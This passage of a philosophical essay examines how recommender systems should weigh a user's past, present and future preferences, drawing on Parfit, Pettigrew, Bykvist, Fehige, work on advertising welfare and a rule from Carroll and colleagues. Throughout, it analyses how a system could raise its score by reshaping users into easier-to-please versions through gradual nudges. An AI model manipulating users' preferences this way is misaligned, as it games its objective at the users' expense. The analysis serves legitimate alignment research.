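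The method also relies on honest answers, and people who know how a system will use their ratings have a reason to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues consider the suggestion that if natural Bob minded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first exposure low enough to outweigh all the later scores of 100. Over ten steps, that first rating would have to be below −900. But conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

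## Past, present and future selves: whose preferences count

Even with a reliable common scale, a designer would still have to decide how much weight each version's points should get. In the essays-and-clips example, suppose A's preferences get weight w and B's get 1 − w, where w lies between 0 and 1. Then

value of an essay = 6w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 + 5w

value of a clip = 4w + 9 × (1 − w) = 9 − 5w

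and the essay wins only if w is more than 0.8. A needs over four times B's weight because B cares four times as much about the choice.

On day 1, A is the user's present self and B is a future self, but by day 8, B is the present self and A is a past one. Whoever sets w therefore decides how much authority past, present and future selves have over one another. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, meets the same difficulty when asking what a prudent life requires. Bricker holds that we must judge people's prudence by their own concept of the good, but that concept changes over their lives.

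### The self that is choosing

One simple rule gives all the weight to the present self, because that self is making the decision. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defends a version of this rule for preferences that rest on ideals or moral beliefs. People can sensibly say that something is true although they used to doubt it or may one day doubt it again, but not that it is true although they don't now believe it. Parfit argues that people likewise have to act on the ideals they now accept, because those are the ones they now think justified.

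Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. According to what Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, a rational person does whatever is best for their life as a whole. If that means satisfying as many of their desires as possible, the young man should avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self, unless the benefits to his other selves are large enough. He would have to give values he finds contemptible the same weight as values he believes in, which Parfit thinks is clearly irrational.

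Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change the conclusion. Parfit argues that if the young man can predict a particular change of mind and believes the later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind.

This argument applies to ideals but not tastes. If A likes essays because A thinks people ought to read serious things, then A has a reason to object to B's evenings of clips. If A just enjoys essays more, it is hard to see why that should determine what B watches next week. Pettigrew also objects that if the present self decided everything, people could never move on from their current values unless doing so happened to serve those values.

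### The selves that live with the result

Future selves have a claim on the present self because they bear the consequences of its decisions. In Pettigrew's picture, the present self received the power to decide from earlier selves and will soon pass it on. It owes some consideration to the later selves its decisions affect, much as one person owes consideration to another.

But a future self's approval can be a poor guide. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk, and she much prefers to wait. Yet if she doesn't, she will probably love her child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, including the healthy child she could have had. She would then be glad that she hadn't waited, but few people would take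 this as a reason not to wait. She would have formed the same bond with the other child, so her gladness is almost no evidence about which choice is better.

### Desires that people have given up

Past selves seem to have the weakest claim, since they can neither choose nor suffer the consequences. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave the example of a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Brandt thought that nobody planning for the boy's welfare would take this wish into account, and that adults ignore their own abandoned desires in the same way. Such cases made him doubt that anyone could measure welfare by adding up satisfied desires, because desires keep changing and there seemed to be no principled way to decide which to include.

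Parfit explains many such cases by saying that people wanted a desire fulfilled only on the condition that they would still have it. Gary's wish to live in Japan may have been conditional in this way, and the boy's wish probably was too, since he expected to enjoy the ride. Once a conditional desire has gone, there is nothing left to satisfy.

Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying regularly into a Venice Preservation Fund. Throughout, his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of the people who saved it. If asked, he would have said that he wanted both even if he later stopped caring. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, and he has only a few years to live, his old desires could outweigh all his present and future ones together. It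 would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

An obvious reply is that people may ignore past desires based on ideals they now reject. Parfit accepts this, except where people see their own change of mind as a corruption. Someone who knows they have grown cynical may still think their younger self was right. But people can also lose a desire without rejecting anything. Parfit's would-be poet stops wanting to write but thinks as highly of poetry as ever. Similarly, a train passenger who hears a stranger describe her ambitions may badly want her to succeed, and a month later no longer think about it, without having decided that her success matters less.

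Parfit says most people would find it hard to believe that the former poet has a strong reason to write poems now, and he doesn't conclude that the old desires must be obeyed. He and Brandt would therefore usually give similar advice, but Parfit's examples show that ignoring past desires needs a justification. The desires were strong and unconditional, and the person who had them need not think them mistaken, so the only thing that seems to count against them is that they are in the past.

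### Treating all times alike

Temporal neutrality is the view that a person's desires count equally whenever they have them. Every moment is the present while it lasts, so this one doesn't seem special. Modesty also supports the view, since a person who has changed their mind before may wonder why they should be more likely to be right now than at other times.

Parfit argues that someone who holds the Self-interest Theory can't rely on either thought. If the date of a desire makes no difference, past desires count in full, and the man with the new passion has to keep paying for Venice. If past desires don't count because the person no longer has them, dates do matter. But the person doesn't have future desires now either, so it is unclear why those should count in full.

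Modesty may also extend to other people's values. If people have no reason to trust their present values more than their past or future ones, they may have no reason to trust their own values more than those of others who are equally rational and well informed. They would then have to give equal weight to everybody's ideals, not just to those they hold at some time in their own life. Parfit thinks that being neutral between the times of one life but not between people is an unstable compromise.

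This is a stronger objection to neutrality about ideals than to neutrality about ordinary enjoyment, which Parfit discusses separately. Suppose the choice between essays and clips is a matter of enjoyment, and we treat all ten days alike. Left alone, the user is A for five days and B for five, so w is 0.5 and a clip beats an essay by 6.5 to 3.5. Under neutrality, clips are then the best recommendation even on day 1, because B's stronger preference about that day outweighs A's. This is odd, since the user is still A on day 1 and B won't experience the clip.

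### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew gives up the search for one self with the authority to decide. He treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and possible future selves, and asks how to combine the members' values, as one might combine the opinions of climate scientists or voters. His rule has three steps:

1. List the possible states of the world in enough detail that each one includes the person's past, present and future utility functions.
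2. For each option, give each state a group utility, α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ. Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities that the person's successive selves in that state give to what happens, and the weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. Multiply each group utility by the probability that the present self gives to that state if the person takes the option. Add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

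Aneri, who is choosing between conservation and the police, can use this rule. Suppose she now rates conservation work at 7 and police work at 4, but would rate police work at 8 after a few years in the police. These numbers are invented but fit Pettigrew's description. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same, so it scores 7. Police work scores 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w, where w is the weight of her present self, so it beats conservation only if w is below 0.25. Under real-time scoring, a slightly better eventual fit was enough for police work to score higher.

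Pettigrew combines the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's probabilities. He argues that all of a person's selves want their beliefs to be true. The present self serves that aim, and wrongs nobody, by relying on its own best estimate once it has taken account of what the others believed or will believe. But the selves have no such shared aim in what they value, so the others could complain if the present self used only its own utilities.

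He also considers combining the selves' rankings, which would avoid the need for a common scale. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always meet three conditions that look modest:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single member's ranking always prevails.
- The group's ordering of two options depends only on how the members order those two.

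Pettigrew would drop the third condition. The Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place in a ranking, violates it because how voters rank other candidates can affect which of two comes out ahead. He thinks this is sometimes reasonable, since someone who ranks three options between essays and clips probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other.

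But a ranking shows only roughly how much people care. In the essays-and-clips example, A ranks an essay first, nothing second and a clip third, and B ranks them in the opposite order. The Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so all three options tie on four points, although B cares far more than A about the choice between an essay and a clip. Pettigrew concludes that if we know how strong people's preferences are, we should use that information.

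His rule has a technical weakness, which he introduces with an example. Two friends, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It is either a biopic, which Maura would rate at 3 and Noni at −5, or a political drama, for which their ratings would be reversed. Each is 75 per cent sure that it is the kind they themselves like, so each values going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. Averaging their values for "seeing the film" gives 1, so they should go, but averaging their values for each kind of film separately gives −1 for both kinds, so they should stay at home.

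Pettigrew shows that the same reversal can happen within one person, when a parent's values change as they learn what their child is like. He thinks the problem can be solved. In the film example, the more detailed description seems the better guide, because the friends agree about going only while each expects a different film.

### What should set the weights

The rule doesn't specify the weights. Pettigrew thinks reason places few limits on them, but that some choices are more sensible than others. He suggests giving more weight to selves that are psychologically closer to the present one, meaning those that share more of its memories and values. This protects people from becoming alienated from their own decisions and stops them from abandoning their values whenever another set would be easier to satisfy.

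For past selves, Pettigrew appeals to gratitude. If an earlier self made sacrifices from which the present self now justly benefits, the present self may owe it to that earlier self to give its values some weight. His character Blandine wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest in music. On the same day, she receives an offer to join a band and another to study physics. Her old ambition may have a claim if her younger self gave up a great deal to put her where she is, but otherwise it has little or none.

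Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's account gives people little practical help. In one example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew advises him to sign, because he is closest to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later prefer to give the money to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to portraits, although her later preference seems morally better.

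Pettigrew could add that morally better preferences deserve more weight, and Burri agrees that nothing in the theory prevents this. But if he can add any consideration that seems reasonable, the theory will fit almost any decision. Pettigrew accepts that there is "a lot of wiggle room" and compares a person who gives weight to future selves with a voter who gives weight to other citizens. Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. The rule at least makes the disagreement precise. Aneri may not know her exact weights, but she can probably say whether her present self deserves more than a quarter of the total.

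Strohmaier (2021), reviewing Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that the book gives too little space to higher-order utilities, the values people place on having certain values. Pettigrew's character Giang shows why they matter. Giang cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolous ones. Spending time with a light-hearted friend could change him in this way. It makes a difference that his present self would welcome the change. A weighted sum can reflect this only if his present self's utility for becoming more frivolous includes both his wish to change and his low opinion of frivolous things.

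### Bykvist's diagonal

Bykvist gives each possible self a say only about the life it would lead. A choice like the decision whether to marry could look like this:

| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | −2 | 0 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life this person leads, they will prefer the other. Bykvist compares only the diagonal entries, which show how much the person would like each life while leading it. The entry is −2 for life 1 and 6 for life 2, so on his view life 2 is better for them.

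This rests on the claim that how good a life is for you doesn't depend on how you would feel about it if you led a different one. Suppose you would rate both lives at −20 if you led life 1, and both at 20 if you led life 2. If every possible self's ratings counted, each life would score −20 + 20 = 0, so the two would be equally good. Yet you would hate leading life 1 and love leading life 2, and if you led life 2, you would never become the self who hates it.

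Counting the preferences you would have in lives you don't lead also makes comparisons depend on irrelevant possibilities. In another of Bykvist's cases, you would rate life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20, whichever of the two you led, so life 2 is clearly better. Then a third life becomes available, in which you would rate life 1 at 50 and life 2 at 5. If we add up the ratings from all three lives, life 1 gets 50 and life 2 gets 45, so including the third life has reversed the order of the other two.

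Pettigrew's rule avoids this problem too, because the group utility of a life includes only selves that exist in that life. The two proposals differ over selves that exist before the choice takes effect. Pettigrew counts Aneri's present dislike of police work, since she has it now whatever she goes on to do. Bykvist excludes such conflicts by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and says that his solution doesn't settle conflicts between attitudes held at different times.

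He has since applied the diagonal to periods within a single life. Moreno (2025) argues against this in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, using the example of someone who owns a watch when young and a ring when old. The young self rates the watch at 10 and the later ring at −5, while the old self rates the earlier watch at −3 and the ring at 7. The diagonal counts only each self's rating of what it owns at the time, which gives the 10 and the 7. But if the young self really minds that the old self will own a ring, Moreno sees no reason to leave this out of an account of how well the young self is doing.

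Moreno thinks the diagonal seems right because people often have a different attitude in mind. Someone who loves grapes now, and will dislike them in old age, doesn't usually care whether their old self gets grapes. They only mean that they would enjoy some today. The same distinction affects the user's ratings. If A rates a clip on day 8 at 4 because A wouldn't much enjoy one now, B can decide about day 8 alone. If A doesn't want to become someone who spends their evenings on clips, the diagonal ignores something that A cares about. The rating is 4 in both cases, so a designer would have to ask A what it means.

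### Creating the selves that will be counted

All these proposals are harder to apply when the choice determines which selves will exist. Suppose the user becomes B only if the system shows clips, and each version's weight is its share of the ten days. Ten essays then score 60 and ten clips 85, as under real-time scoring, so the system again gets a higher score by turning the user into the version that is easier to please.

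A designer could fix the weights in advance, but if future selves have any weight, a sufficiently enthusiastic one can still outweigh the present self unless the common scale caps ratings. Suppose the starting self always gets a weight of 0.9 and whoever the user becomes gets 0.1. With B as the new self, a clip scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5, while an essay scores 6 because the user stays A. If the system could instead turn the user into an enthusiast who rates a clip at 25, the clip would score 3.6 + 2.5 = 6.1 and beat the essay.

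Pettigrew's suggestion about psychological closeness helps here, because it would give less weight to a self that has changed a great deal. But this protects the user only if the system always measures closeness from the same starting point. If it resets the starting point to the user's current self each day, it could still change them a great deal through small steps, because each new self would be close to the last.

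Pettigrew describes a related trick in his discussion of the Borda count. Someone who wants to join the police, but whose future selves would rather be librarians, could train themselves to dislike libraries. This would move the librarian's job down their own ranking and shift the total towards the police. He doesn't worry much about this, because it isn't obvious that people can change their own preferences at will. A recommender that learns from millions of users may be able to change their preferences more easily than they can themselves.

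Bykvist tries to exclude one kind of created desire. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one. If satisfying any preference is good for a person, they could improve their life by acquiring more preferences like this on days when they have no headache. Bykvist replies that people dislike headaches but are neutral about not having one, and that only getting something they positively favour is good for them. This excludes the headache preferences but not B's desire for clips, because B positively likes them. Bykvist says his theory doesn't yet deal with the creation and satisfaction of new desires.

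### Fehige on created preferences

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a more radical view, which he calls antifrustrationism. On this view, having a satisfied preference is, other things being equal, exactly as good as not having the preference at all. Only frustrated preferences affect how good things are, by making them worse. In his example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate has a new satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that this has done her any good.

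A simple way to apply this to the user is to add up how far each day's recommendation falls short of what that day's version of the user would have liked best. In the original example, where the user becomes B on day 6 anyway, five essays followed by five clips never fall short and score 0. Ten clips score −2, because A would have preferred an essay on day 1. Ten essays score −40, because B falls 8 points short on each of the last five days. Real-time scoring put the ten clips ten points ahead of the mixed plan for making the user B early, and this method removes that advantage. It also protects Bob better, because his first exposure to conspiracy theories still loses 100 points and the pleasure he later takes in them can never make up for it.

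If satisfied preferences add nothing, as this view holds, then a long and happy life with one frustrated wish is worse than no life at all. Few people can accept this. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing suffering, considers the critiques of the view by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting that philosophers have published.

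The view also has awkward results for people who already exist. If Bob comes to love opera, his enjoyment of it has no value in itself. A defender of Fehige could answer that most people already want their lives to contain new pleasures, so opera satisfies a wish Bob had all along. That may be true of Bob, but it makes the value of every new interest depend on whether it satisfies an earlier wish.

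Adding up satisfaction rewards a system for creating enthusiasts. Subtracting frustration also gives it an incentive to change people, because it can reduce frustration by getting them to want less as well as by giving them what they want. Suppose a reader loves excellent essays, but only three each month are good enough, so the reader is disappointed on most days. A system could bring their frustration down to zero by dulling their taste until any essay would do. If they mind losing their taste, that counts as a frustration, but months of easy contentment might outweigh it.

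### When somebody else is choosing

Most of these arguments concern people choosing for themselves, and several fail when a company or its software chooses for them. Parfit's young man has to act on the ideals he now accepts because he can't step outside his own present view. A recommender's designer isn't confined to the user's present view, and a designer who followed the same reasoning would act on his or her own present ideals, which might be neither A's nor B's.

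If the user's past self made sacrifices, it is the user who owes gratitude for them, not a company. Pettigrew gives authority to the present self, which inherits its power from earlier selves and soon has to pass it on to the self that lives with the result. That authority doesn't transfer to a company either, because a company doesn't receive its power in this way and doesn't have to live as the user's later self. Pettigrew treats the question of when governments may intervene in people's lives as a further problem.

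Choosing the weights is also different when a company does it for its users. When Aneri gives her future self more weight than her present self, she takes the risk herself. If a company does the same for its users, they bear the risk, while the company may benefit, because any weight below 0.8 for A favours clips and it may earn more from people who watch them. The company could ask users to set the weight, but A and B would probably give different answers, and its recommendations affect which of them answers.

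## Verdicts on which every version of the person agrees

A designer who can't justify any particular weights can sometimes do without them. In the essays-and-clips example, five essays followed by five clips score 50 by both A and B, while ten days of nothing score 45 by both. The mixed plan is therefore better whatever weight each version gets. The comparison doesn't need a common scale either, because each version compares the plans using only its own numbers. But this approach helps only if the versions agree often enough, and about things that matter.

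### Advertising judged by two sets of tastes

Dixit and Norman (1978) take a similar approach to advertising in *Advertising and Welfare*. If an advertisement makes people want a product more, the extra purchases may be a waste by their old tastes but a benefit by their new ones. Dixit and Norman argue that there can still be too much advertising by both standards. They add consumers' gains (what a product is worth to them minus its price) to companies' profits, then compare the totals before and after the advertising, first using the old tastes for both totals and then using the new tastes for both.

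Suppose a monopolist makes a product for 5 a unit and sells 100 units at a price of 10. A campaign costing 15 raises demand slightly, so the most profitable price becomes 10.10 and sales rise to 102. The company's revenue after production costs rises from 500 to 520.20, so it is 5.20 better off after paying for the campaign.

The campaign has produced two more units, which are worth about 9.95 each by the old tastes and about 10.15 by the new. Each costs 5 to make, so their net benefit is 9.90 by the old tastes and 10.30 by the new, and neither covers the 15 spent on the campaign. The company still makes a profit because it charges an extra 0.10 on each of the 100 units that people would have bought anyway. Its customers lose the same amount, so this gain adds nothing to the combined total for the company and its customers.

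For any small increase in advertising that raises the price, both sets of tastes put the change in welfare at roughly

change in profit − (units sold before × rise in price)

which in the example is 5.20 − 10 = −4.80. Advertising of this kind has to be profitable to be worthwhile for society, but being profitable is not enough. A monopolist that has already chosen its most profitable amount of advertising would lose almost nothing by advertising slightly less, and its customers would pay less. Dixit and Norman conclude that there is too much of this advertising even by the tastes it creates.

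Fisher and McGowan (1979) objected in a comment. After the campaign, each of the first 100 units is worth 0.20 more to the people who buy it. Dixit and Norman judge both situations by the same tastes, so they leave out this gain, as they acknowledge. If we judge the situation before the campaign by the old tastes and the one after it by the new tastes, consumers gain 10.10, and total welfare rises by 15.30 instead of falling. Fisher and McGowan point out that buyers may really get more from an advertised product, for instance because it now brings them prestige. In that case the product has improved and the buyers' tastes, strictly speaking, haven't changed. But if the campaign has changed only their tastes, counting the extra 20 amounts to real-time scoring, which rewards the advertiser for making people easier to please. Dixit and Norman (1979) replied in the same issue.

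Shapiro (1980), in another comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, found a gap in the argument when there is more than one consumer. Suppose a theatre has one seat left and sells it for the most that anyone will pay. Ann values it at 12 and Ben at 8, so Ann gets it. A campaign then raises Ben's valuation to 20 while Ann's stays at 12, so Ben gets it instead. The switch is a loss of 4 by the old tastes and a gain of 8 by the new ones. Dixit and Norman miss the gain because they assume that, even before the campaign, goods went to the people who value them most by the new tastes. The example shows that the verdict can depend on which tastes are used, but it doesn't show how large such gains usually are, because Ben's tastes change a great deal and Dixit and Norman's result is about small amounts of advertising.

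In the monopolist's case, the verdicts agreed because a small campaign hardly changes people's tastes. The two estimates of the change in welfare differed by only 0.40. A and B agree on much less because they rank essays and clips in opposite orders.

### One welcome step after another

One response is to break a large change of preference into small ones. Von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) compares preferences that change with the economy to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. Such a rod could still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed.

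Suppose people's ratings of three kinds of music depend on which kind they are used to:

| Used to | Rating of pop | Rating of musicals | Rating of opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Musicals | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Opera | 2 | 6 | 9 |

A pop listener would refuse to switch directly to opera, but would accept musicals and, after getting used to them, would accept opera. Von Weizsäcker calls this an improvement sequence, because the person prefers the new option to the current one at the time of each switch. No improvement sequence leads back from opera to pop, so opera counts as better in that sense.

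This reasoning fails if a sequence of improvements can return to its starting option, since each option in the sequence would then count as better than itself. Von Weizsäcker prevents this by requiring preferences to be adaptive, meaning that a person who prefers y to x while accustomed to x still prefers y after becoming accustomed to y. Someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Philosophers also use "adaptive preferences" for a moral complaint about people who learn to want only what they can get. Von Weizsäcker's condition excludes self-defeating choices like Bykvist's marriage example, where each option makes the person prefer the other, but it allows self-confirming ones.

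He gives a short proof for the special case where people rate each option most highly when they are used to it, as in the table. Let u₀ stand for the ratings of someone used to x₀, u₁ for those of someone used to x₁, and so on. If x₀, x₁, x₂ is an improvement sequence, then

u₀(x₀) < u₀(x₁) ≤ u₁(x₁) < u₁(x₂) ≤ u₂(x₂)

For pop, musicals and opera, the ratings are 5 < 6 ≤ 7 < 8 ≤ 9. Each "<" holds because the step is an improvement, and each "≤" holds because getting used to an option never lowers its rating. People's rating of what they currently have therefore rises with every step, so they can never return to where they started.

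Outside this special case, adaptive preferences are not enough. Suppose people in Berlin rank Paris first, Berlin second and Rome third. People in Paris rank Rome first, then Paris, then Berlin, and people in Rome rank Berlin first, then Rome, then Paris. Someone who starts in Berlin and always moves to their first choice is glad of each move, but is back in Berlin after three. Von Weizsäcker rules out such cases with further assumptions, including that small differences in goods or tastes don't suddenly reverse a preference and that people always prefer more of a good to less. The second assumption fails for A, who would rather have nothing than a clip.

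Von Weizsäcker published a version of the theory for two goods in 1971, but he recalls that many theorists thought it would not extend to more. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he states the general result that improvement sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive. When preferences are adaptive, the economist has one fixed ranking that shows what people can reach by steps they would welcome, even though their preferences change along the way.

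Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, doubts that the end of such a path is better than its beginning. At the start, the pop listener thinks musicals are better than pop and opera is worse. Once used to musicals, they think opera is better than musicals. The economist who concludes that opera is better than pop overrules the listener's original judgment.

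Von Weizsäcker tries to justify this with his Improvement Axiom, which states that people who can either follow a path of improvements or stay where they are will choose the path, even though they know it will change their preferences. Vanberg finds this plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but much less so for drinking and smoking, which also become more attractive with habit.

The axiom assumes more than it appears to. By the pop listener's own ratings, a period each of pop, musicals and opera scores 5 + 6 + 3 = 14, while three periods of pop score 15. The listener would choose the path from pop to opera only if they gave some weight to the tastes they will have later. So the approach still depends on a judgement about how much later preferences should count.

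Vanberg also warns that the ranking could justify coercion. If opera is truly better than pop, a government might make people listen to it straight away, as a parent makes a child play the piano. If people's freedom to choose is what matters, economists don't need to know which option is truly better.

Because a recommender chooses the steps, it could use a series of welcome changes to reach an unwelcome result. It might lead a reader from essays to short articles, then to captioned pictures and finally to clips. The reader could welcome each change, even though they would have refused at the start to give up essays for clips. Each step needs approval only from the version of the reader who takes it, and other versions may object.

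### A range of preferences

Governments face a similar problem when their policies change what people want. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, cite evidence that people who move from a city with good public transport to one built around cars often keep their old habits and own fewer cars. How much people lose from a climate policy depends partly on how much they mind giving things up. If a new transport system makes them care less about driving, they lose less by their new preferences than by their old ones.

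*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) discusses Ljubljana, which in 2007 presented a plan that included closing its centre to cars. Many people opposed the plan, but approval was high once the centre was car-free. If opponents had wrongly feared that shops would close, their later view was simply better informed. But they may also have come to want different things. One could try to decide between the two views by asking which fits better with everything else residents care about. The article argues that this works for small interventions, such as moving the cakes in a cafeteria, but that a change as large as Ljubljana's may also alter the other things people care about.

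It proposes treating such a person as having a single, imprecise preference that covers a range of values. The economist sets aside any judgements that rest on false beliefs and takes the range of those that remain. For example, Simon has two standing tickets for a football match. He would sell them for 20 euros when he is thinking about his career, for 30 when he is thinking about the match, and for 100 when he mistakenly believes that they are for seats. Once the 100-euro judgement is excluded, using the tickets is worth between 20 and 30 euros to him. If someone could get them for him for 10 euros, doing so would be worthwhile by either remaining judgement.

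Sometimes the range of preferences is too wide to decide anything. Suppose an energy-efficient appliance has an even chance of saving its owner 1,500 euros or losing them 1,000. Someone who gives gains and losses equal weight values it at 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 250 euros. Someone who counts losses double values it at −250 euros. A law that allows only efficient appliances might move people from the second attitude to the first, so their preferences can't show whether the law is good for them.

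The article's solution is to treat preferences as evidence about welfare and to use other evidence, such as a randomised trial, to choose between values within the range. Policymakers may not go outside the range, whatever the other evidence suggests, so they cannot impose a view that people do not hold in any of the relevant circumstances. However, someone still has to decide what the trial should measure. If it measures satisfaction after the law has taken effect, the answers come from people whose attitudes the law has already changed.

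Comparing plans by their ranges of value can also hide agreement between versions of the person. Suppose the old preferences value one plan at 5 and another at 6, and the new preferences value them at 8 and 9. The ranges, 5 to 8 and 6 to 9, overlap, but the second plan is better under both sets of preferences. Comparing the plans separately for each version is therefore safer.

### At least as good as doing nothing

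Carroll and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule for AI systems, which has two parts:

- A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction by every reachable version of the person. In symbols, EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable cognitive state θ, where EU_θ is the expected total when the preferences in θ score every step.
- Among the policies that pass this test, the system must choose an efficient one. This means that no other passing policy is at least as good by every version and better by at least one.

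In the essays-and-clips example, a ten-day mix with k essays scores 40 + 2k by A and 90 − 8k by B. To match the 45 that inaction scores, k must be at least 2.5 for A and at most 5.625 for B. Of the plans that fill all ten days, only those with three, four or five essays pass:

| Essays | Clips | Score by A | Score by B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 44 | 74 | Fails by A |
| 3 | 7 | 46 | 66 | Passes |
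| 4 | 6 | 48 | 58 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | Passes |
| 6 | 4 | 52 | 42 | Fails by B |

Inaction always passes the first test, because it is as good as itself. Here it is inefficient, though, because all three mixes are better according to both versions. The rule does not choose among the three, because each extra essay makes the mix better according to A and worse according to B. A designer could choose by weighting the two versions again, which would favour five essays if A's weight is above 0.8 and three if it is below. A badly chosen weight would now do less damage, because neither version would judge the result worse than inaction.

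The rule also ignores the order of the days, because each version judges all ten, including those the user spends as the other version. Both versions give a score of 50 to five clips followed by five essays, and to five essays followed by five clips. But in the first plan, the user becomes B on day 2 and later spends five days on essays, which B dislikes. Real-time scoring gives that plan 4 + 4 × 9 + 5 × 1 = 45. It gives the second plan 5 × 6 + 5 × 9 = 75, because the user becomes B on day 6 even without having seen a clip, so B judges all five clips.

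Now suppose a day of nothing is worth 5.5 to each version instead of 4.5, so inaction scores 55. A accepts a mix only if it has at least eight essays, and B only if it has at most four. Including some days of nothing doesn't help, so only inaction passes. No plan can guarantee both versions more than 5 points a day, so the rule forbids every recommendation once inaction is worth more than that.

Carroll and colleagues consider this caution the rule's main drawback. In Bob's case, it forbids the system from showing him conspiracy theories, but also from introducing him to the opera he would come to love. It could also forbid a tutor from teaching a pupil who hates mathematics, if the pupil currently prefers to be left alone. They suggest that when the rule permits only inaction, designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all.

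That may be sensible for an app that exists to fill people's evenings, but doing nothing has drawbacks too. When doing nothing is worth 5.5 a day, it spares A the 15 points that ten clips would take away, but deprives B of the 35 points they would bring. The rule lets A veto the clips however large B's gain would be. A plan that fails may still be a good one, since failing shows only that at least one version would rather have nothing.

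### Who gets a veto

A version counts as reachable if some policy could bring it about, even if nobody would want to use that policy. Suppose the system could also turn the user into C, who rates both essays and clips at 0 and getting neither at 4.5. C would veto all three mixes, although no sensible designer would create C. Adding a version can only reduce the number of plans that pass, so the rule becomes stricter as systems become able to change people in more ways.

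A designer might leave C out because the system will never create it, but a company could use a similar excuse to leave out any version that objects to its plans. For example, if it ignored A because the user is about to become B anyway, ten clips would pass and be the only efficient plan. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the designer knows every reachable version, what it prefers and how it comes about. In practice, someone has to estimate all this, including the preferences of people the user may never become.

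As with baseline-path scoring, the designer has to decide what counts as doing without the system. If both versions of the person rate a blank screen at 4.5 a day and a chronological feed at 5.5, this decision alone determines whether the system may recommend anything else.

Even with a complete list of versions, people in the model can't object directly to a change in their preferences. They can score only what happens and what the system does. If A dislikes the idea of becoming B, A can express this only by giving lower ratings to the clips that cause the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate preference changes directly might better reflect their autonomy.

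Carroll and colleagues also point out that someone might want a system to follow the preferences they would have if they were wiser and better informed, even if they will never become that person. The rule leaves out that version's preferences, and the researchers think including them would require further difficult judgements about values.

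## Preferences endorsed on reflection

Many people would trust a wiser version of themselves, who had thought the matter through, over any version a recommender might produce. If A and B disagree about clips, perhaps the system should follow the preferences that the user endorses on reflection. But endorsing a preference can mean wanting to have it, being someone who would still have it if they knew all the relevant facts, or being glad later to have acquired it. A smoker may know all the risks and still want cigarettes, but wish they didn't. A new parent may be glad of a change in their values that they would have refused a year earlier. For each meaning, we need to ask whether a system could get the user's endorsement by changing the user.

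### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people are distinctive in having wants about their own wants. A craving for a drug is a first-order desire, and a wish to be free of the craving is a second-order one. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug, but also wants not to, and wants to act on the second desire. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on a "wanton".

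A recommender could use this distinction by following the desires users want to act on. If someone watches clips every night but wishes they didn't, the system should help them stop.

Voorhoeve similarly distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes stay the same, from extended preferences, which also rank the tastes themselves. Two gourmands might enjoy the same dishes equally, but only one would gladly swap the taste for fine food for a taste for music, as long as there was enough music to listen to. An assistant could not distinguish them from a record of their meals, and if it gradually turned both into music lovers, it would be doing what only one of them wanted.

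Drawing on Frankfurt's later work, Voorhoeve argues that people without preferences they endorse on reflection would lack something important. Any direction in their lives would come from causes in which they played no active part. Voorhoeve says much the same about someone who ranks possible tastes only by how easy they are to satisfy. A system that maximises real-time satisfaction treats all its users as if they ranked tastes this way.

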